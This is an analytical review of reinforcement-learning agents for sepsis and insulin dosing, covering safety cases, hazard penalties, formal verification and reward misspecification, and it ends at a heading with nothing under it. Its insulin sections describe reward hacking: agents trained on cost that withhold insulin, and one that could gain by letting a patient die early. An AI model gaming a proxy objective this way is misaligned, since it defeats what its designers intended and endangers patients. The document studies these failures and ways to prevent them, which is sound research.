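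If the agent doesn't take the previous dose into account, a small change in the patient can produce a large change in the recommended treatment. Suppose the network assigns a value of 9.0 to no vasopressor, 8.9 to the highest level and 8.5 to the levels in between. Four hours later, a slightly different blood test result raises only the highest level's value, to 9.1. The agent always chooses the option with the largest value, so it now recommends going from no vasopressor straight to the highest level.

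Adding the previous dose to the state makes gradual changes possible, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer them. The agent would learn to prefer them only if sudden jumps in dose led to lower rewards in the records, which the records are poorly suited to show. Doctors seldom make such jumps, and four-hour averages hide what happens right afterwards. If a patient's MAP is 40 mmHg for ten minutes and 70 for the rest of the four hours, the average is still almost 69.

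### The test on 2,160 patients

The five vasopressor levels had medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, so the largest possible change was 0.786, between no vasopressor and the highest level. Jia and colleagues found the largest change in dose from one step to the next for each of 2,160 test patients, and estimated the value of each policy.

| Policy | Steps with any vasopressor | Patients with a change of 0.786 | Estimated value |
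|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15% | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 38% | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 24% | 170 (7.87%) | 8.07 |

A change of 0.786 between four-hour steps isn't necessarily abrupt at the bedside. A doctor using Hospira's increments could go from zero to 0.786 in eight to sixteen adjustments within one step. The data also record only the highest dose in each step. If a patient comes off 0.5 gradually during one step and receives nothing in the next, the record shows a drop from the highest level to zero. The 2.6% figure therefore probably overstates how often doctors made sudden changes. But the same levels and time steps apply to the learned policy, so they cannot explain why its figure was 13 times as high. The policy also gives one dose for the whole four hours, with no instructions for reaching it gradually.

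Researchers have since measured abrupt changes in an agent that chooses doses on a continuous scale as well.

### A threshold that almost every jump passes

The first modification was an extra feature in the state, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous step. The second was a new term in the training loss,

λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0),

where V is the dose the agent currently recommends minus the dose in the previous step, and λ₂ sets the weight of the term. Any change of up to 0.75 costs nothing. With the five median doses, the term before multiplication by λ₂ is:

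| Previous dose | Recommended dose | Size of change | Loss term ÷ λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.786 | 0.516 | 0 |
| 0.135 | 0.786 | 0.651 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.036 |
| 0.786 | 0 | 0.786 | 0.036 |

The penalty applies only to moves between the lowest and highest levels. An agent could give 0.04 in one step and 0.786 in the next without any penalty, although that increase is at least seven times Hospira's largest increment. The test counted the same extreme moves that the penalty covers, so the fall from 756 patients to 170 does not show how often the modified policy made jumps just below the threshold. Jia and colleagues also plotted each patient's largest change and describe the modified policy as much smoother overall, but the summary table in their later paper groups every change from 0 to 0.75 as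 "small-medium".

### Whether the new term could guide training

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it. The new term depends on the network only through which dose has the highest estimated value. Suppose the previous dose was zero, and the network's estimated values are 9.10 for the highest dose level and 9.00 for the next-best option. The term is then 0.036. If a small adjustment to the weights lowers 9.10 to 9.09, the same dose is still chosen and the term is still 0.036. Its slope is zero, so it has no effect on the weight updates, whatever the size of λ₂. The term changes only when a different dose comes to have the highest estimated value, and that change is a sudden jump with no usable slope.

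As written, the term cannot guide training. The code may differ from the equation, for example by replacing the highest-valued dose with a weighted average of all the doses, which has a slope. The term could also have had an indirect effect if the team used the total loss to choose between training runs. Even with a usable slope, the term would be weak. An estimate that is wrong by one point adds 1 to the squared-error part of the loss, and λ₂ would have to be about 28 for the worst possible jump to add as much.

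The extra feature probably accounts for most of the improvement. Lu and colleagues had found that leaving past doses out of the state led their agent to recommend far more vasopressor, and here the share of steps with a vasopressor fell from 38% to 24% once the state included some dose history. A policy that starts the drug less often has fewer opportunities to change the dose suddenly. But Jia and colleagues did not train a version with only one of the two changes. They also report a single policy of each kind, so chance differences between training runs, like those Lu and colleagues saw, may account for part of the improvement.

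The feature is also less informative than the previous dose itself would have been. A patient held at zero and a patient held at 0.786 both have a change of zero, yet recommending 0.786 is a jump only for the first. Jia and colleagues also describe the feature as the difference between the "current" and previous doses. If the current dose is the one that doctors gave in the same step, the feature partly reveals the decision the agent is supposed to make. The agent may then have become steadier by copying the doctors, and in use the feature would require a dose that nobody had chosen yet.

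A more direct remedy is to check each recommendation before anyone acts on it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) tested both approaches on *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from hospital records. Training with penalties for breaking four guideline-based rules still left a violation rate of 22.88%, and a filter that checked each action before execution reduced it to 0.41%. In Jia's work, a filter that blocked moves between the lowest and highest levels would have prevented all 170 remaining cases.

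### The unsafe policy had the higher estimated value

Jia and colleagues estimated that the policy with sudden jumps in 35% of patients outperformed the clinicians by 3.74 points, while the modified policy outperformed them by only 0.91 points. They still preferred the modified policy because it was closer to clinical knowledge.

It is sensible to prefer the modified policy, even though the value estimates favor the policy that makes sudden changes. The estimates came from a model of patients fitted to the same four-hour records and scored with the same kind of reward, so they miss most of the harm from a sudden change. But anyone who distrusts the estimates has no good evidence that the modified policy is better than the doctors. In the 2017 study, Raghu and colleagues had already warned that their value estimates might be unreliable, since they often depended on a fitted model alone.

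Jia and colleagues also showed that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the recommended ones, and took this as a sign that the policies were valid. This was true of both policies, so it couldn't be used to tell which was safer. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same kind of pattern with random doses.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often have to write one, and England's National Health Service requires one for health IT. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) built a partial safety case around the modified policy.

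They began with how a hospital would use the agent. A doctor first proposes a dose, then sees the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision. This order lets researchers measure how much the agent influences doctors, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

A team of two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then went through this workflow, asking at each point what would happen if an action were missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. They identified six hazards for vasopressors, such as a delayed dose or the wrong drug, and analysed the sudden change of dose in detail, finding 19 possible causes. A kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's miscalculation or another patient's test results could each cause a sudden change without any fault in the agent. Five of the causes were in the agent's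 design: its state, reward, training loss, settings and training data.

The team turned these five causes into design requirements, under the main requirement that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice". They judged that the modified policy met the main requirement, with large changes in 8% of patients compared with 3% for clinicians. But they had not defined "close" numerically, and 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Setting a numerical limit before the test would have made the judgement much easier to check.

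The argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors is controlled, and the claims below it break this into parts. Jia and colleagues left the branches for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards undeveloped. For sudden changes, they relied on six barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump and its alarms, the policy's design, its evaluation, the selection of patient data, and interpretability, meaning doctors can understand what drives a recommendation.

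Two of these barriers are weaker than they look. The design barrier includes the new loss term as a control, but as written that term has no effect on the network's weights. The evidence for interpretability was a ranking of the features that best predicted whether the policy would recommend a vasopressor, with SOFA at the top. When Carey and colleagues trained the model ten times, the importance scores varied so much that many features could have swapped places in the ranking. They concluded that the ranking was not a useful way to evaluate the model. Two of Carey's colleagues, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli, had also worked on the safety case.

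The barriers outside the agent are more convincing, because a doctor or nurse who notices a recommended jump to 0.786 can refuse it. Jia and colleagues had not yet tried the system with clinicians, so it is unknown how often clinicians would do this. They intended the safety case to prepare for a pilot study and a randomised trial.

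## Four hazardous sepsis decisions written into the reward

The AI Clinician's developers later examined its safety with Yan Jia and other safety engineers at the University of York. According to the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia identified a basic hazard in the system, which had no fixed rule to stop it from recommending an obviously dangerous treatment. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them, and retrained the system with a penalty for each.

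Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case while a system is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if a test fails. Festor and colleagues concentrated on the requirements, the training and the tests that followed, and did not cover data management or bedside trials.

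AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Specialists can agree that a scan shows cancer, but nobody can label the right dose for a patient in septic shock. Festor and colleagues therefore used expert opinion and published research to describe extreme underdosing and overdosing, cases on which they expected doctors to agree.

### The four scenarios

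Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures are in mmHg.

| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous decision | Cases | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
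| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Highest fluid level, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The cases come from 984,269 data points in MIMIC-III, each describing one patient during one time step. The four counts for doctors add to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total that Festor and colleagues report. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

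The thresholds let an agent avoid the penalty with a token treatment or a dose just under the limit. A patient with a MAP of 45 who gets 25 mL of fluid per hour and no vasopressor falls outside scenario A, and a patient with a MAP of 110 on 0.60 µg/kg/min of vasopressor falls outside scenario B. After retraining, the agent recommended low vasopressor doses more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low pressure, which is plausible, but their count would be the same if the doses were too small to help.

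### What a 30-point penalty can change

An offline agent learns only from recorded decisions, so Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor's decision had matched one of the hazardous scenarios. At the AI Clinician's original rate of two points per percentage point of survival, the penalty equals a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. If the agent estimates that a hazardous decision raises a patient's chance of survival from 70% to 80%, the decision gains 20 points but loses 30, so the agent avoids it. If the estimated rise is from 70% to 90%, the gain of 40 points exceeds the penalty and the agent still recommends the decision. The penalty discourages hazardous decisions without forbidding them, so the system still lacked the kind of fixed rule Jia had found missing.

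Festor and colleagues chose the figure by trial and error and describe it as necessary and sufficient to change the policy. They used the training data to compare the agents with the doctors, rather than stating how many hazardous recommendations would be acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues advise stating such criteria explicitly.

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of data points | Compared with doctors | Estimated value |
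|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% | – | 0 |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.04% | 7% fewer | 99.5 |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.92% | 12% fewer | 90 |

Retraining with a penalty removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or 5.7% of the original agent's total. The original agent already had more than half of the retrained agent's advantage over the doctors.

### Why most hazardous recommendations remained

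Festor and colleagues do not explain why so many hazardous recommendations remained, but the design of the AI Clinician suggests two reasons. The scenarios depend on one patient's blood pressure, whereas the AI Clinician recommends one treatment for everyone in a group of similar patients. If doctors left 100 patients in a group untreated and ten of them had a MAP below 55, the average penalty for giving no treatment would be only 3 points, equivalent to a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of survival. If the agent still recommends no treatment for the group, every patient in it with a MAP below 55 adds to the count of hazardous recommendations.

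The other likely reason is confounding by indication. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and these patients usually survive. If 85% of the untreated patients in a group lived and only 65% of the treated ones did, withholding treatment would appear 40 points better than giving it. A 30-point penalty for withholding it would not change the recommendation, even if treatment had helped everyone who received it.

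A larger penalty would overcome this, but it would also affect patients who do not meet the rule. At 200 points, the average penalty in the group of 100 would be 20 points, which might lead the agent to treat the 90 patients whose pressure was above the limit. Checking each recommendation against the patient's own measurements, like the filter Zhang and Mi tested, avoids this side effect. But it allows no exceptions, so the rule has to be right.

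### Comparing values under different rewards

The retrained policy's estimated value was 9.5 points below the original's, and Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance. But the two figures measure different things, because only the retrained policy's value includes the penalties. Leaving discounting aside,

value with penalties = value from survival alone − 30 × expected number of hazardous decisions per patient.

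The 9.5-point gap could consist entirely of penalties, in which case the retrained policy makes about one hazardous decision for every three patients and saves as many lives as the original, or entirely of lost survival, in which case mortality is 4.75 percentage points higher. The agent still made thousands of hazardous recommendations, so penalties probably account for at least part of the gap, but the published values don't show how much. Scoring both policies on survival alone and reporting hazardous decisions separately would make the comparison clearer.

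Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the added penalties should lower the retrained policy's value, but point out that it is still far above the doctors' value, which includes no penalties. The comparison is fair in one respect, since penalties can only count against the retrained policy. Still, the values are hard to believe. On the original scale, a value of 99.5 implies that 99.75% of patients would survive, and a value of 0 implies that half of the doctors' patients died.

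### A rule that half the doctors broke

In scenario A, doctors made the "unsafe" decision in 53.7% of cases. Either they often failed to treat dangerously low blood pressure, or the rule leaves out something they knew.

Festor and colleagues trained a separate model for each scenario to predict when doctors would make the hazardous decision. In scenario A, doctors made it more often when patients had low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation, so they may have accepted a low reading in someone who was otherwise doing well. Some of the untreated patients were dying, and their doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment. The researchers tried to exclude these patients but concede that some remained. Those who remained inflate the count of unsafe decisions and distort what the agent learns.

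The case that doctors erred is stronger in scenario D, where they gave large volumes of fluid more often to patients who were producing little urine. Festor and colleagues call this a common response that may do harm without helping the kidneys. In scenario B, doctors may have left some very sick patients on high vasopressor doses by mistake, but other patients may have needed the higher blood pressure. After bleeding around the brain, for example, doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

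Missing context seems the more likely explanation for much of the 53.7% in scenario A, because the decision was most common in the patients who could best tolerate it. The counts are not enough to confirm or rule this out, and Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether the decisions led to worse outcomes, because off-policy evaluation is difficult. Reading the notes for a random sample of the 15,630 decisions would be a better test.

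Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison across a range of values. The original agent made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in every scenario except C, where the difference was not statistically significant. The test overstates the certainty of these results because it treats data points as independent, although each patient contributes many. Festor and colleagues used CVP, which they call a poor proxy for fluid volume, because the database held nothing better.

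The rule for scenario A also ignores duration because it applies to one data point at a time, although Festor and colleagues describe the danger as *sustained* untreated low pressure. It counts a brief dip to 54 as a violation but not twelve hours at 56. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that designers should judge safety over a sequence of steps because single decisions are hard to classify as safe.

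Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the requirements its developers write down. The gap is narrower for extreme doses than for ordinary ones. In Festor, Nagendran and colleagues' *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (2023), 38 intensive care doctors treated simulated patients and received advice presented as coming from an AI. Their own doses varied widely even when they had identical information, but they stopped 83% of the recommendations designed to be unsafe, compared with 29% of the safe ones. Rules against extremes therefore have some basis in shared judgement. Relying on a doctor to catch bad recommendations still has limits, since about one in six of the unsafe ones got through, or one in twelve if requests for a senior opinion count as catching them.

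### Checking a policy against written rules

Designers can also test a finished policy against written rules, whether or not those rules were part of its reward. Imrie and colleagues recommend that a separate team do this, using tests the developers have not seen. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle met its safety requirements in 500 random trials. When the testers started it close to an obstacle, it reached its goal in 57.6% of trials, below the required 60%, and spent an average of 23 time steps in unsafe zones, above the limit of 20. Festor and colleagues, by contrast, used the same four scenarios to set the penalty and to judge the result.

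Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, calculated a sepsis policy's behaviour instead of sampling it. The COOL-MC tool is built around a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, the simulated benchmark with 716 states and the AI Clinician's 25 types of action.

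Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, the model gives the probability of each next state. The probability p(s) of ever reaching a hazard from state s is then

p(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × p(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where p is 1 in a hazardous state and 0 once the patient's record has ended without one. Suppose that at each step a stable patient has a 70% chance of recovering, a 10% chance of falling into dangerously low pressure and a 20% chance of staying the same. Then p = 0.1 + 0.2p, so p is 12.5%. Festor and colleagues counted recommendations for patients whom doctors had treated up to that point. The model checker instead follows the policy's own decisions, so it includes dangers that the policy itself creates.

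Gross labelled states by their average measurements. "Low blood pressure" meant the lowest quarter of values and "high SOFA" meant the highest quarter, so neither label corresponds to a clinical threshold. The policy was "safe" only in the sense that, during training, a safeguard replaced any action that did not give the best possible chance of survival in the model. No rule limited doses.

| Question | Probability |
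|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Lowest achievable chance of ever having low blood pressure | 52.7% |
| Survival under the trained policy | 87.5% |
| Trained policy gives maximum fluid and no vasopressor at some point | 54.1% |
| Trained policy gives the maximum of both at some point | 10.3% |

The trained policy achieved the best possible survival, but Gross found that in 93.4% of states, the fluid given over the previous four hours influenced its choice more than any other feature. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose and gives too little weight to the patient's condition. Some reliance on past doses is desirable, as Lu and colleagues' experiment showed. The policy also received only one fixed description of each state, so it may have used past fluid just to tell the states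 apart. In either case, it could fail on patients whose fluid history and condition are related differently.

Gross also suggests asking a question close to scenario A, how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report an answer. COOL-MC could compute this probability exactly for the model. Whether it would hold for real patients depends on how well the model represents them.

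The survival range in the table gives a rough check on the values Festor and colleagues reported. ICU-Sepsis comes from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, selected in much the same way. On the AI Clinician's scale, without discounting, the benchmark's best policy would score 75 and its worst about 27. Festor's values fall outside this range, at 99.5 for the original agent and 0 for the doctors. The two projects prepared their data differently, but gaps this large are further reason not to read Festor's values as survival rates.

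The model can hide the harm caused by rare doses. If doctors chose an action 20 times or fewer in a state, *ICU-Sepsis* gives it the average outcome of the more common actions there. Suppose doctors gave the highest vasopressor dose five times in some state and four of the patients died. The benchmark leaves out those deaths, so a policy that recommends the dose appears no more dangerous than a random choice among the usual treatments. COOL-MC can report how often a policy would recommend such a dose if someone has written a rule against it, but it cannot use this model to show that the dose is harmful.

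## Insulin dosing with a misspecified reward in simulation

The sepsis researchers could only estimate how their policies would affect patients. In a simulator, researchers can let an agent give any dose and watch the result. They can also train the agent on a proxy reward and score it on the outcome the designer wanted, which shows how a mistake in the proxy affects that outcome.

Several groups have done this with simulated type 1 diabetes. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years and can kill within days if the patient gets none. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness.

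### The simulated patient

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first of these experiments, which used an extended version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of readings and insulin doses (96 numbers) and chooses the next dose. It gets information about meals only through their effect on glucose.

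This design avoids two weaknesses of the sepsis agents, because its state includes past doses and its time steps are short. So if the agent doses badly, the reward is more likely to be the cause than it was for the sepsis agents.

Pan and colleagues scored health with a risk index that Boris Kovatchev and co-workers had developed for diabetes care. In its standard form, the risk of a glucose level G, in mg/dL, is

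risk(G) = 10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381].

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions. It is about 8 at both 70 and 180, the usual limits of the target range. Because of the logarithm, a fall in glucose adds more risk than an equal rise, so a reading of 50 has about the same risk as a reading of 250.

### Trading health against cost

Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise the health risk, then scored them on the expected cost of treatment, reasoning that a patient who struggles to afford insulin might choose the cheapest plan over the safest. The cost combines insulin, at $0.32 a unit, with emergency visits for hypoglycaemia, at $1,350 each.

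To make the agents more capable, the researchers enlarged their neural networks. The larger networks reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than 4,200 extra units for every visit they prevented. The true reward did not drop suddenly as the glucose agents' networks grew, but it sometimes did in the study's traffic and pandemic simulations, where the agents switched to a different strategy at a certain network size.

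Few doctors would call the larger glucose agents a failure, since they kept the patient healthier. Later studies made the test more relevant to safety by swapping the proxy and true rewards. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the agent trains on financial cost, and the true reward measures health. Under Pan's cost estimate, withholding insulin saves money on both the drug and emergency treatment for hypoglycaemia, while high glucose adds no cost. An agent trained on cost alone ended with a health score about eight times as bad as that of a policy copied from a conventional insulin controller.

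### How a reasonable proxy fails

This failure is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward but does badly on the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that would exclude rewards that never made sense in the first place. They start from a reference policy, some existing way of acting that the designer has in mind. A proxy P for the true reward R is reasonable if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

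r = E[(P − mean P)/σ_P × (R − mean R)/σ_R] > 0.

The means, the standard deviations σ and the expectation refer to the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on P earns less *true* reward than the reference policy. By this definition, an agent that barely beats a poor reference policy has not hacked its reward, even if a much better policy was possible.

Cost can be a reasonable stand-in for health because a competent controller gives large doses when glucose is high and small ones when it is normal, so the patient is usually healthy when treatment costs little. The invented example below has three situations, and the last three columns show the share of time that each of three policies spends in each situation.

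| Situation | Cost | Risk | Reference policy | Better control | No insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose, small dose | 1 | 2 | 79% | 89% | 0% |
| High glucose, large dose | 4 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Very high glucose, no dose | 0 | 60 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| *Average cost* | | | 1.59 | 1.29 | 0 |
| *Average risk* | | | 4.18 | 3.38 | 60 |

Under the reference policy, cost and risk have a correlation of 0.38, so low cost looks like a proxy for health. Better glucose control lowers both. Giving no insulin lowers the cost to zero but raises the risk to 60, and an agent trained only to minimize cost will choose it.

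The correlation arose because the controller responded to high glucose, and it disappears when the agent stops doing so. This is a form of confounding by indication. A good reference policy also makes the flaw harder to detect. If the controller had left very high glucose untreated 5% of the time instead of 1%, with normal glucose 75% of the time, the correlation would have been slightly negative, and the designer might have noticed the problem.

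The general argument takes a few lines. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy can then be written as

P = r × R + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 that is uncorrelated with R under the reference policy. Training can raise P by raising R, by raising e, or both. For a new policy, rearranging gives

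average R = [average P − √(1 − r²) × average e] / r.

The average error is zero under the reference policy, but it may not be zero under a different one. In the example, the agent that gives no insulin scores better on its proxy only because it moves to a situation where the error is large.

### A penalty for leaving familiar situations

The error can grow only if the new policy spends its time differently from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

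χ² = E[μ_new(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1],

where μ(s, a), the occupancy measure, is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and the expectation is over the new policy's own states and actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error cannot exceed √χ². Substituting this limit into the last equation gives their main theorem:

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r,

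with both improvements in standard deviations. The theorem suggests training the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²). The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

In the insulin example, λ is about 1.12. Better control has a √χ² of 0.25 and a penalized score of −1.57, slightly above the reference policy's −1.59. Giving no insulin has a √χ² of 9.95 and a penalized score of −11.15. The penalty therefore switches the agent's choice from giving no insulin to better control. The theorem guarantees that better control lowers the average risk by at least 0.28, and the actual reduction is 0.80.

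The χ² divergence also indicates how much data is available to evaluate a policy. The effective sample size from importance sampling is roughly the number of observations divided by 1 + χ². For the policy that gives no insulin, the effective sample is the 1% of the reference data in which the controller gave no dose.

A simpler penalty would compare only the doses that the two policies choose in the same state. Chatbot training commonly uses this kind of penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues show why it can fail for insulin. If an agent gives slightly less insulin than the controller at every step, its doses stay close to the controller's, but the shortfall accumulates and glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy counts the unusual glucose levels as well as the doses.

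| Glucose policy | True reward (thousands, median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on doses only | −74.8 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

When the penalty covered both states and doses, the agent closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained directly on health, but when it covered doses alone, the agent did no better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes rare situations less severely than χ² does, and got similar results: −73.4 for doses alone and −48.9 for states and doses. For insulin, what the penalty covered therefore mattered much more than which formula it used.

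These are the best results from a range of penalty weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the researchers chose the best weight by checking the true reward, which a real designer does not have. The theorem gives a weight if r is known, but calculating r also requires the true reward.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

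Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of them is worst for it. This worst case has an exact formula. If D is the proxy improvement in standard deviations, then

true improvement ≥ r × D − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − D²).

In the insulin example, this raises the guaranteed reduction in risk from 0.28 to 0.40.

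Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same glucose task, using a scale where the reference policy scores zero. They found that the auxiliary network that estimates the occupancy ratios in Laidlaw's method had barely learned anything in the original version, so the table also includes a version with more training for that network.

| Method | True reward (thousands) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
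| Laidlaw's penalty | 6.0 | −27.5 |
| Laidlaw's penalty, ratio network trained longer | 6.3 | −8.8 |
| Worst-case training | 6.3 | −1.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the worst-case improvement came from training the ratio network for longer, which also increased the total training time from about 7 hours to 37. The new objective improved the worst case further but did not raise the true reward. The worst-case score with the new objective is still below zero, so the assumptions allow a true reward under which the agent does worse than the controller.

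Liu and colleagues also assumed a high correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which for glucose was 0.9. A higher r leaves less room for the true reward to differ from the proxy, so choosing it this way can lead to too much trust in the proxy. In their traffic and gardening tasks, agents trained at 0.9 were much less robust than those trained at 0.3 or 0.4, and Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value.

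### Repairing the proxy with feedback

These penalties limit the damage from a bad proxy but leave the proxy as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(state, action, next state).

Each round starts by training an agent on the current reward and collecting 39 records of its treatment and 39 of the reference policy's. A simulated expert compares each of the agent's records with each of the reference policy's, 1,521 pairs in all, and picks the one it prefers in each pair. A neural network then learns g from these choices.

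The expert prefers record A to record B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's total true reward minus B's. Many corrections could explain the same preferences, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. The first keeps the correction g close to zero for pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and favours lowering the reward of the worse record over raising that of the better one. The second term suits a proxy that overrates bad behaviour. The repair still worked for the cost proxy, which also underrates good treatment because insulin costs money.

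After two rounds, or 3,042 comparisons, the glucose agent did substantially better than agents from all the rival methods, which included learning a reward from preferences alone and training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty like Laidlaw's. New agents trained on the repaired reward from different random starting points also learned near-optimal policies. But when the researchers trained the glucose agents for much longer than they had during the repair, performance got worse. The repair had removed the errors that agents found within the original training time, and longer training probably exposed others.

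The feedback would be hard to obtain from doctors. Each glucose record covers almost seven days, a third of a 20-day run, and contains 1,920 readings. At one minute per comparison, a round would take about 25 hours. Since the comparisons involve only 78 records, a doctor could probably supply much of the same information by rating each record once.

The simulated expert's answers come from the true reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, so the first day of each record carries about 94% of the weight. A doctor would probably care just as much about severe hypoglycaemia on the fifth day as on the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier answers only in a small grid-based game, where doubling the noise level reduced performance.

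### What carries over to patients

The researchers chose a proxy that they knew would fail. No hospital would reward an insulin pump only for saving money, whereas the sepsis designers chose lactate, SOFA and survival because they thought these were good measures to reward. The score of −599 shows how far a proxy can diverge from health, but not how often this would happen with a carefully designed reward. A subtler error would probably do less harm to each patient but be harder to notice, because outside a simulator there is no true reward to check against.

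The "true" reward is itself a proxy, since it scores glucose levels rather than the complications that patients want to avoid. In Hatgis-Kessell's version of the simulation, the reward is zero at every step after a patient dies. Zero is the best possible score when the reward only subtracts cost or risk, so an agent could gain by letting the patient die early unless death has its own penalty.

The simulation's reference policy is another advantage over hospitals. It imitates a tuned controller that sets each dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Unlike with doctors, researchers can run it for as long as they like and know everything it responds to. A penalty for departing from doctors' practice would preserve their mistakes along with their good judgement. For example, if the doctors in Festor's data were wrong to leave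 low blood pressure untreated, the penalty would discourage an agent from treating it.

Laidlaw's penalty and the repair method also require running the new policy to see which states it reaches. A designer with only hospital records would have to estimate those states. Hospital measurements arrive irregularly, and other researchers have studied this problem with resampling experiments in a diabetes simulator.

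The finding about small differences in dose should carry over more easily, because it depends on how treatment accumulates and not on the choice of proxy. The insulin results suggest that checking whether a policy stays close to the doctors' own should include looking at the patient's resulting condition as well as comparing doses. A cap on each dose, or on each change of dose, would not have stopped the agent that gave slightly too little insulin at every step.

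## Fixed dose limits that led an agent to withhold treatment

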